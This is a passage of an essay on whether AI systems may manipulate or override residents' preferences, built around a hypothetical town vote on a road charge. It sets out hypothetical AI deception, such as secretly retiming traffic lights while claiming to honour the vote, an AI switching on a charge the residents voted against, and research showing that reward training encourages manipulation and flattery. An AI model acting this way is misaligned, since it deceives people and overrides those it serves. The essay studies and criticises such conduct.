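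Yudkowsky's list of what a helper might do for Fred contains the same range. The helper could advise him to ask for box B, open both boxes and let him look, hand him box B, or destroy box A. The helper could also secretly move the diamond into box A, so that Fred gets both what he asked for and what he wanted. Fred would be pleased, and would still believe that he had chosen the right box. In the town, a system could do the equivalent by announcing that driving was still free, as residents had voted, and then retiming the traffic lights until traffic fell as much as it would have under the charge. Residents would probably blame roadworks for the delays, and nobody would think to demand a vote on the lights.

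## AI systems that change the preferences they measure

An AI system that estimates what residents would want can also change their preferences. In the hypothetical town, residents might ask the council's system how the road charge would affect them, and its answers might favour the charge because the system predicts that they will come to like it. Their preferences then depend partly on the system, as they already depend on years of free driving. If the council later checks the prediction against residents' opinions, the system will already have influenced those opinions.

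### An estimate that comes true

A toy model with invented numbers illustrates the problem. Support for the charge starts at 40 per cent, and the system estimates "true" support at 55 per cent. Each month its advice closes a tenth of the remaining gap between the two. In the first month the gap is 15 points, so support rises by 1.5 points to 41.5 per cent. After *n* months, support is 55 − 15 × 0.9ⁿ per cent. It reaches 49.8 per cent in the tenth month and 50.3 in the eleventh. If the council then holds a vote, the charge wins and the system seems to have been right.

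It would have seemed right with other estimates too.

| System's estimate | Support after 6 months | Support after 12 months | Month in which support passes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 42.3% | 43.6% | Never |
| 55% | 47.0% | 50.8% | 11th |
| 70% | 54.1% | 61.5% | 4th |

Support moves towards the estimate in every row, so the movement is not evidence that the estimate was correct. The model also does not specify how the advice changes support. Residents may have learned that their journeys would be shorter, or they may have grown tired of arguing with the machine.

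A system that learns from opinions it has influenced can become more confident in its own mistakes. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, imagine radiologists who come to rely on an AI system and confirm its suggestions, while the system learns from their confirmations. But they are mostly concerned with the opposite effect, where people adapt to a system in ways that make its predictions wrong. For example, a forecast that one candidate will win may lead more of the other's supporters to vote. In the town, opponents of the charge who notice that the advice always favours it might stop asking for advice, or vote no out of annoyance.

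### Rewarding a system for satisfying people

In the toy model nobody intended the system to change opinions. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, showed how ordinary training could encourage a system to do so. Developers often train AI systems to maximise a reward, a score that represents how well each action satisfies someone's preferences, and they usually treat those preferences as fixed. Carroll and colleagues instead let the system's actions change both the world and the person's state of mind, which they write as θ. It includes her beliefs and emotions as well as her preferences. The total reward over *H* steps then depends on which state of mind scores each step:

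- Σ R(θₜ) scores each action by her state of mind at the time.
- Σ R(θ₀) scores every action by her state of mind at the start.
- Σ R(θ_H) scores every action by her state of mind at the end.

In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He scores this at −100 at first and at +100 once it has made him a conspiracy theorist. If the system uses Bob's score at each step, it loses 100 on the first step and gains 100 on each later one, so showing him the theories raises its total if it plans at least three steps ahead. If only his final state of mind counts, showing them raises its total even if it plans only one step ahead.

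Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time resemble the first formula. Chatbots trained on people's ratings of finished answers resemble the third, which may help explain why some of them flatter their users. Both matches are approximate because real training involves many other details.

The mathematics does not show that the influence is bad. If the system offered a child piano lessons that she hated at first and later loved, the scores could be the same as Bob's, and many parents would approve. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the formal structure of a case may not be enough to identify the right objective, so someone still has to judge which changes of mind are acceptable.

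### Induced wants in an AI-run economy

The same problem affects markets. According to the first fundamental theorem of welfare economics, under certain conditions a competitive market reaches an outcome in which nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. The theorem takes preferences as given. *Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) restates the theorem for an economy in which AI systems buy, sell and advise. One added condition is that nobody can manipulate another person's beliefs or how she forms preferences, unless prices compensate for the manipulation or institutions govern it.

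If a firm sells a cheap service while changing what its customers want, the condition fails. The market might still be efficient, but the theorem no longer shows that it is. Perrier suggests a corrective charge on the firm as one remedy. To set the charge, a regulator would need a standard for measuring the harm to customers, and their current preferences are a poor one because the firm has altered them.

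Perrier (2026), in a companion paper also called *Post-AGI Economies*, separates this kind of manipulation from changes that come from a person's own "admissible learning" or from public information. The distinction is easy to apply to a traffic forecast on the council's website, but harder to apply to a system that tells each resident whichever true fact is most likely to change her vote.

Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, warns that AI may become very good at satisfying wants it helped to create, and stresses that people must be able to refuse, to leave and to revise their aims. Being able to leave protects shoppers better than it protects voters, who can't opt out of the result of a vote.

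### What persuasion experiments have found

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a language model instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and, in the average condition, moved people 9.4 points towards the model's side, compared with people who had no such conversation.

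One method resembled what Carroll and colleagues had warned about. The researchers trained a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind, then had the system send the most persuasive of at least 12 candidate replies, as judged by that model. With open-source models, this added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect and cut the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than one point.

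*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human persuaders who argued for the same British policies by text. The table gives effects in points on the 0–100 scale, relative to a non-political chat.

| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
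| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Returning debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without those limits, compared with 12 with them, which suggests it won mainly by supplying more information. But accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants were hardly more likely to suspect a partner who made more false ones. A council therefore can't assume that residents who change their minds after talking to such a system have learned something.

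AI can also influence people who never asked for its opinion. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) had 1,506 people write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. Both their posts and their answers to a survey afterwards leaned towards that side. In later experiments on other political issues, Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues found that warning people about the assistant's bias did not prevent the shift.

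### How long the effects last

Most of the persuasion wears off. In the 2025 experiments, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. For the 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 participants again after 5 to 10 months. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

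An effect that falls from 12.9 to 1.9 over ten months at a steady rate loses about 17 per cent of what remains each month. If the town's gains in the toy model fade that quickly, support levels off at about 46 per cent. To produce a majority, the advice would have to close more than a third of the gap every month, instead of a tenth.

But the charge needs a majority only on the day of the vote. If the system persuades 11 opponents in the week before, the charge passes and stays in force after they return to their old opinion.

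### From experiments to elections

None of these studies measured votes in an election. A rise of 9.4 points in average agreement does not mean that 9.4 per cent of people would vote differently, since many people may only have become less sure of their view. In the 2026 study, 48 per cent of people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human persuader. But the participants were paid volunteers who gave the conversation their attention, and nobody argued the other side.

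Another experiment in the 2026 study measured real donations. Participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to AI or to a professional canvasser. AI raised about 15p more per person than the canvassers did. About four and a half months later, the researchers detected no effect of either on a new decision to donate.

Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for presidential candidates before the 2024 American election. A chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. This was a change in what people told researchers, and real campaigns have a poor record of changing votes. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact had an average effect of zero on candidate choice in American general elections.

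Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that how many people a message reaches may matter more than how persuasive it is, and that few people will choose to spend 14 minutes debating policy with a chatbot. The town's system might avoid both obstacles. Residents would use it anyway, perhaps to look up bus times, and it might have no rival. A road charge also has no party label on the ballot, so voters may be easier to persuade than in a presidential election.

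### Safeguards and their costs

The council could estimate the system's influence with a comparison group. It might give the advice to 50 residents chosen at random and withhold it from the other 50. If support reaches 50 per cent in the first group and stays at 40 in the second, the advice may have added 10 points. With groups this small, though, the difference could easily be due to chance. Residents also talk to their neighbours, which would spread the advice's influence to the second group and make the effect look smaller. Another drawback is that half the town would have to vote without the advice, even if it is useful.

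*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) proposes limits on how far a system may move people's preferences from where they would have been under some baseline, both at any one time and in total. A cap of 5 points would stop support in the toy model at 45 per cent. But the same cap would be far too loose in a town split 51 to 49, where a 2-point change reverses the result.

A cap also needs a baseline, and nobody can observe what residents would have wanted without the system. Kanwal and Tran admit that using no intervention as the baseline is inadequate where existing preferences already reflect harms such as discrimination or addiction. A strict cap would then preserve the effects of those harms. For education, they suggest comparing the system with a human tutor, which allows more influence but requires someone to decide what a good tutor would do.

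Developers could make a system plan only a short way ahead, so that slow manipulation never increases its reward. The system would then be less capable, and quick manipulation could still increase its reward. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a recommender system that looks one step ahead always chooses clickbait, because its planning leaves out the later loss of trust.

If the system is judged by the preferences people held before they used it, it gains nothing by making them easier to please, but this standard also blocks legitimate learning. Carroll and colleagues describe Charlie, who begins with unhealthy patterns of thought that he endorses. A therapy chatbot that serves his initial preferences would encourage those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. In the town, such a system would keep acting on the opposition of the 12 residents who had been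 given the wrong traffic forecast, even after they had seen the right one. Updating the preferences every year might not help, because the system may have strengthened the original ones by then.

A more flexible rule would hold people's aims fixed and let their beliefs change. The woman who wants short journeys could then learn that the charge will shorten hers. Kanwal and Tran model beliefs separately from preferences, and would forbid a system from making the factual beliefs behind people's preferences less accurate. Their rule covers false claims about traffic but not moral disagreement, and it would let a system give residents only the true facts that favour the charge. Holding aims fixed would also prevent residents from changing their aims for good reasons, as people do when they have children.

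Carroll and colleagues propose a stricter test. A system may act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person could come to have. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes. With 18 residents who favour whichever policy is in force, the system could neither introduce the charge nor scrap it. The test would prevent the system from manipulating them into supporting a new policy, but only by keeping the town's existing policy.

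## Where the comparison between a state and an AI system fails

Governments often act against what people say they want, sometimes with good results. Whether an AI system whose forecasts are as good as a government's may do the same depends on what entitles governments to intervene, and on how much of that entitlement a designer or lawmaker could give to an AI system.

### Mandate and direction

A legislature makes laws because a constitution gives it that job and voters choose its members. An AI system acts on instructions from its developer and its operator, the organisation that uses it. In the hypothetical town, the operator is the council. If the law doesn't let the council set aside a vote, the council can't gain that power by using an AI system.

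Residents could give the AI system the mandate it lacks, for instance by agreeing in advance to one-year trials of the schemes it recommends, so the lack isn't inherent to AI. But a system that takes this power because it predicts residents would have agreed has no mandate, even if the prediction is accurate.

It also matters whether a system enforces a majority's decision or overrides it. In most of Sunstein's examples, a majority passes a law that limits private choices. An AI system can help enforce such a law. If a town votes for a speed limit of 20 miles an hour, cars that are built not to exceed it enforce the majority's decision against individual drivers, as a police officer would. A system that introduces a charge after 60 of 100 residents have voted against it overrides the majority. This is closer to what British MPs did when they ended hanging against public opinion, but the MPs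 didn't claim that the public secretly agreed with them, and voters could remove them. No redesign can get rid of the difference from Sunstein's examples, because any system that overrides a majority has to act against it.

### When a refusal becomes coercion

Refusing to help people is usually much milder than imposing something on them. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, offer a way to tell when a refusal becomes serious by distinguishing authority from coercive power. A teacher has authority over her pupils because her instructions give them reasons to act, while a police officer has coercive power because he can restrict what people are free to do. A self-driving car that won't go above a certain speed forces its passenger to travel slowly without commanding him to. For this reason, Steingrüber and Baum think coercion is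 the more pressing worry about AI systems. A system that runs a road charge raises questions of both authority and coercion, because it also sends drivers bills that they are expected to pay.

Where there is coercion, they regard the people who set the system's rules as the main coercers and the system as their tool. A man who limits what his partner can do with her bank account is coercing her, even though the bank's computer blocks the payments. In the town, the coercers would be the council that installed the system and perhaps the company that decided how the system interprets "what the residents want". Neither could excuse itself by saying that the computer made the decision.

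Whether a refusal coerces anyone depends on the alternatives. Steingrüber and Baum imagine an AI assistant that won't buy meat. If its user can easily switch to another assistant or walk to the butcher, the refusal doesn't coerce her, just as a vegan supermarket doesn't coerce its customers. If everyone has to shop through that assistant, she can't get meat without great trouble, and the refusal may well be coercive. Having several assistants on sale doesn't guarantee her an alternative, because assistants that run on the same model with the same rules will all refuse her.

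### Who should write the rules

Steingrüber and Baum ask whether the danger of coercion is a reason to let the people whom an AI system affects decide its rules, instead of moral experts. To show that it is, someone would have to establish four claims:

1. An AI system's rules can coerce its users.
2. Such coercion would be unjustified.
3. A democratic procedure could justify it.
4. Leaving the rules to experts could not prevent unjustified coercion.

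They find difficulties with all four. One difficulty with the second claim is that experts might be able to justify coercion without knowing which moral theory is right. The philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord argue that in such cases one should choose the action with the highest expected choiceworthiness. Suppose the experts think there is a 60 per cent chance that respecting votes matters most, in which case imposing the charge scores −10, and a 40 per cent chance that only welfare matters, in which case it scores +20. If free driving scores 0 on both views, the charge scores (0.6 × −10) + (0.4 × 20) = 2, so they should impose it. If they had put the gain in welfare at 10 points instead of 20, the total would have been −2. Neither view includes a rate for converting its points into the other's, so residents could reasonably object that the experts' choice of scale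 had determined the result.

A democratic procedure faces the problem Holmes raised about constitutions. Someone has to choose the voters and the voting rule first, and people who disagree with those choices may reject the result. This is serious for a company that invites the public to vote on its model's rules, because the company picks the participants and writes the questions. It is less serious for the town, whose residents were voting under an electoral law long before the town considered buying an AI system.

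Steingrüber and Baum also worry that people who disagree deeply will agree on very little. Everyone in the town might accept that the system mustn't falsify a traffic forecast, but disagree about what it should do when the forecast and the vote conflict. The developer would then have to decide, and the danger of coercion would return.

One objection to the fourth claim is that experts could avoid coercing people by ensuring that everyone can choose among systems with different rules. Steingrüber and Baum conclude that the best arrangement may combine expert judgement and public participation with safeguards against AI monopolies. That seems sensible for chatbots and shopping assistants, but it does little for the 60 opponents of the road charge, because a road can have only one charge at a time, however many companies compete to run it.

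### What Anthropic and OpenAI want their models to do

Two leading developers have published how they want their models to treat people's choices. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, issued in January 2026, tells Claude models to respect a user's right to decide about things "within their own life and purview". If a user wants a programming error fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude may object but should then try to fix it as the user asked. Anthropic also wants Claude to care about users' long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic or assuming too much about what they "really" want.

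These rules fit private choices better than votes, since a road charge isn't one resident's to decide. Anthropic also ranks the parties who may instruct Claude by trust, normally with itself first, then operators, then users. In the town, the council would be the operator, and a resident who asks the system about buses would be a user. A resident who never uses the system would be neither, so Claude should consider her interests but needn't follow her instructions. Her vote would bind the system only if the council told it to follow the result.

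If the council itself wanted to ignore the vote, Claude would have to use its judgement. Anthropic wants it to weigh values including self-determination, political freedom, and the rule of law and legitimate authority, and to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether the power comes from a fair process, whether people can still challenge it, and whether those who hold it act openly. A mayor who secretly introduced a road charge would do badly on all three counts, though Anthropic is mainly concerned with much more extreme power grabs.

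Anthropic holds Claude to a higher standard when it acts without being asked, and generally treats harm Claude causes directly as worse than harm someone else causes with its help. In Anthropic's examples, a financial adviser who moves a client's money into bad investments unasked is more to blame than one who does so on the client's instructions, and a locksmith who breaks into a house is more to blame than one who taught a burglar to pick locks. A system that switches on a charge nobody requested would therefore need a much stronger justification than one that helps a councillor draft a speech supporting the charge.

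Claude may also refuse a task, but it should do so openly. It needn't give its reasons, but it shouldn't pretend to help while deliberately doing worse work, for instance by writing a weak leaflet for opponents of the charge.

OpenAI relies more on a fixed order of instructions. It explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that benefiting humanity is its own goal and that it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. It wants them to follow a "chain of command" made up of its rules and the instructions of developers and users, even when some people would disagree with the result. If OpenAI trained models to decide which instructions to obey by its own view of what is good for society, it would be judging morality on a very broad scale. So a model should help a user write a business plan for a tobacco company without first asking the user to justify the business.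 By the same reasoning, a model shouldn't introduce a road charge merely because it expects the town to benefit.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) calls human safety and human rights paramount. The October 2025 edition also commits the company to not letting anyone use its models to undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic processes. A council that used such a model to cancel the effect of a vote would seem to be using it in this way.

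*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI systems should do more than respect people's choices. They should also help people flourish, which includes having good health, close relationships and a sense of purpose. The paper recognises that such a system could become paternalistic if it pushed users towards a few values without disclosing them. It therefore contrasts "consented guidance", where people authorise a system to help them act on their higher-order goals, with "technocratic imposition", where someone else sets those goals.

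A resident who wishes he drove less could give this kind of consent by asking the system to suggest a bus every morning. Consent is harder for a whole town, because the 40 supporters of the charge can't authorise guidance for the other 60. Laukkonen and colleagues want communities as well as individuals to be able to decide what a system should aim for, and a town usually makes such decisions by vote.

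### Removal, reasons and appeal

Residents have several ways to control a council. A designer or lawmaker could provide an equivalent of most of them for an AI system.

| What residents can do about a council | What the equivalent for an AI system would require |
|---|---|
| Vote it out | A contract that the town can end quickly, and staff who can still run the roads without the system |
| Demand its reasons | Publication of the forecast and of the data and assumptions behind it |
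| Appeal against a decision | A tribunal with the power to reverse the system's decisions and the knowledge to judge them |
| Take it to court for exceeding its powers | A law that lists what the system may decide, and somebody who is liable if it goes further |

Residents need their own way to shut off an AI system, although a defender of AI might argue that software is already easier to remove than a mayor with three years left to serve. Anthropic, for example, wants Claude to comply with a genuine request from the company to pause, even if Claude disagrees, but that doesn't give residents the power to pause it.

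Residents also need to know what they are voting to keep. Trivedi and colleagues point out that developers can change a model within days, while laws and customs take much longer to adapt. If the supplier updates the town's system a week after the vote, the town no longer has the version residents approved. The council could insist on a fixed version, but the town would then miss any improvements.

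Giving reasons is harder to arrange. A language model can fluently explain almost any decision, whether or not the explanation describes what led to it. Anthropic wants Claude's visible reasoning to reflect the reasoning that drives its behaviour, but residents cannot easily check that it does. They can, however, check a published assumption, such as the share of opponents the system predicted would change their minds, and dispute it as they would a council traffic engineer's figure.

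An appeal has to go to someone other than the original decision-maker. If the clerk who hears it asks the same model whether its first decision was right, she will probably get the same answer.

Legal limits are the easiest to write down, but they protect a vote only as far as the law does. Kazeev and Phan think AI systems should never help anyone evade legitimate adjudication or gain arbitrary power. If the town's vote was legally binding, a system that kept to this limit couldn't introduce the charge. If the vote was advisory, the council could lawfully introduce the charge, and a system bound only by the law would have no reason to refuse.

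### One model in many towns

A council's mistakes mostly affect its own town, but one model may advise thousands of councils in dozens of countries. Anthropic recognises a version of this problem in that Claude talks to so many people at once that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same.

Suppose 200 towns vote on road charges, and in each there is a 10 per cent chance that whoever runs the roads will wrongly override the vote. If the towns rely on their own officials, who make mistakes independently, about 20 towns will have their votes wrongly overridden, and their residents can compare their situation with that of the other 180. If all 200 towns use one AI model, with a 10 per cent chance of a flaw that causes wrong overrides in every town, the expected number is still 20, but the error will affect either every town or none. If it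 affects every town, residents will have no unaffected town to compare with their own.

Laukkonen and colleagues favour many legitimate centres of oversight instead of one. A Swiss canton with binding referendums and an English council with advisory ones could give the same model different instructions. That would remove part of the problem, but developers keep some rules that no customer can change. OpenAI describes its own fixed rules as mostly prohibitions, such as a ban on helping to make bombs. Few towns would want to change those, but a fixed rule about when to disregard a vote would be much harder to accept.

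Private ownership makes this worse, because the people who set such rules answer to a company. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, objects that Anthropic has placed itself at the top of its own hierarchy, above everyone who uses Claude. It argues that whether to use AI to identify bombing targets is a question for legislatures, treaties and democratic publics, and shouldn't depend on the moral fortitude of one chief executive. It adds that a very thorough company constitution can make such questions look settled when they should remain open to public debate. A Lawfare article asks who has the power to give such a document constitutional authority.

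Anthropic has to train its models to do something in difficult cases, and published rules are better than secret ones. That is a good reason to publish the rules, but publishing a rule doesn't give a company authority over people who never agreed to it. OpenAI has made many changes to its Model Spec in response to public feedback, but people inside the company approve the final text.

Public ownership would remove the company, but a government that owned the only model could influence what citizens hear about its own policies. It would probably be safer to let several companies compete to supply the system and give a public body the power to inspect it.

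### Whether an outsider would judge more fairly

The mayor wants to win the next election and may own a house near the centre, but an AI system has neither interest. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, considers whether this could make a language model a fairer judge. The philosopher John Rawls asked people to imagine choosing principles of justice without knowing their own class, race, gender or talents. People can't forget these traits, but a language model doesn't have them. It also has no citizenship and loses nothing when taxes rise. Neuman suggests that it might offer a "view from everywhere" because it has learned from the writing of many kinds of people.

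He treats this as a hypothesis to test. A model may just average the opinions in its training data, or repeat the cautious institutional language that its training rewarded. Its developer also has interests. The town's system doesn't need votes, but the company that sells it needs the council to renew the contract, so it has a reason to supply forecasts the council will like.

The same reasons that make the system look impartial also make it an outsider. If the mayor imposes a charge, she has to pay it when she drives, and she may meet the night cleaner who can't afford it. The system will never pay it, and no design can change that, even one that lowers the system's score whenever a resident suffers.

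Outsiders can have authority, though. Several Pacific island states appoint foreign judges to their highest courts, and few people think this makes their rulings void. But the judges hold office under the local constitution and are personally responsible for their decisions. An AI system lacks a resident's claim to an equal say and can't be personally responsible for its decisions, so any authority it has must come from people who can be. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) summarises a chapter in which Ahn and colleagues reach a similar view. They want judgement, disagreement and responsibility to remain human activities, with algorithms under democratic oversight.

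AI has a clearer advantage in testing. A council could test an AI system on 10,000 invented votes before using it and reject it if it overrode even one, which nobody could do with a mayor before she takes office. Passing would be good evidence that the system respects votes. It would be much weaker evidence that a system overrides votes only when it should, because the testers would have to know what the residents of each invented town really wanted. OpenAI also warns that training can't cover every situation, and that a model may do the right thing in training for unintended reasons and behave differently elsewhere.

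The system may also have more information than the council about traffic, and perhaps about how opinions change. That is a good reason to consult it, but Estlund's objection to rule by experts applies to software too. A mayor who lets the system decide still faces the overrider's dilemma.

### Three systems in the town

Suppose first that the system only advises. It tells residents that their vote may have rested on a mistake, because 12 of the 60 opponents had the wrong traffic forecast. It publishes the correct forecast, shows how it calculated the figures and suggests a second vote. The charge wins by 51 to 49 if 11 of the 12 change sides and loses by the same margin if only nine do, but the residents decide either way. Revel and Pénigaud compare the proper use of such tools to a compass, which helps people find their way without prescribing a route.

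This system needs little more authority than a newspaper does, but it could still abuse its position. Kazeev and Phan would let an AI system choose its framing and emphasis, as an honest doctor does, provided it doesn't make anything up. Anthropic's stricter rule also forbids selective emphasis that creates a false impression. That rule suits a town vote better, because a patient can ask another doctor, whereas the residents may have only one system with access to the traffic data, and AI can be persuasive even when it is wrong. The system should therefore report findings that weaken the case for the charge, and correct the 40 supporters' mistakes as readily as the 60 opponents'.

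In the second case, a national statute allows a roads agency to suspend the result of a local vote for 60 days if the official forecast contained a serious error. The agency's AI tool for checking forecasts finds such an error, and an official reads its report, agrees and orders the suspension. The tool's finding has legal effect because legislators, whom the residents helped to elect, gave the agency this power. In that sense the tool shares some of the agency's authority, much as a speed camera shares some of the police's authority.

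The tool has no more authority than the statute gives the agency. A prediction that support for the charge will grow can't justify a longer delay, because growing support isn't an error in the forecast. The official also has to make a real decision. If she has approved all 200 delays the tool recommended, after two minutes' thought each, the tool is in effect using a power that the statute gave her.

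A delay isn't neutral either, because it favours whatever is already in force. The town rejected the charge, so suspending the result has little effect on the 60 opponents, who can go on driving for free. If the charge had won by 60 to 40, the same delay would have given the losing side two more months of free driving. A fair statute would apply whichever side had won, allow only one delay so that the agency couldn't keep postponing a result it disliked, and require a new vote at the end.

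In the third case, the system switches on the charge despite the vote because it predicts that 58 residents will come to support it. A better-designed system could answer some of the objections by publishing its forecast, stopping the charge as soon as a tribunal told it to, and refunding every driver if support was still below half after a year. OpenAI wants its models to favour reversible actions and keep them in proportion to the task, and a refund would help with that. But if the charge stopped a woman from driving to see her mother on Sundays, a refund wouldn't give her those visits back. Even if the charge were fully reversible, the residents would have spent a year under a rule they had rejected.

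If the mayor ordered the system to do this, she has overridden her voters, and using software gives her no additional right to do so. If nobody ordered it, the residents are worse off. They can vote out the council for buying the system, but no candidate will have made the decision or be able to defend it.

Overriding the vote may also cause practical problems. Trivedi and colleagues argue that an arrangement can coordinate people only while they accept it, and that people who think it illegitimate will resist it or find ways round it. Drivers who believe a machine has cancelled their vote may cover their number plates or cut through side streets, and the traffic forecast that was supposed to justify the charge will then be wrong.
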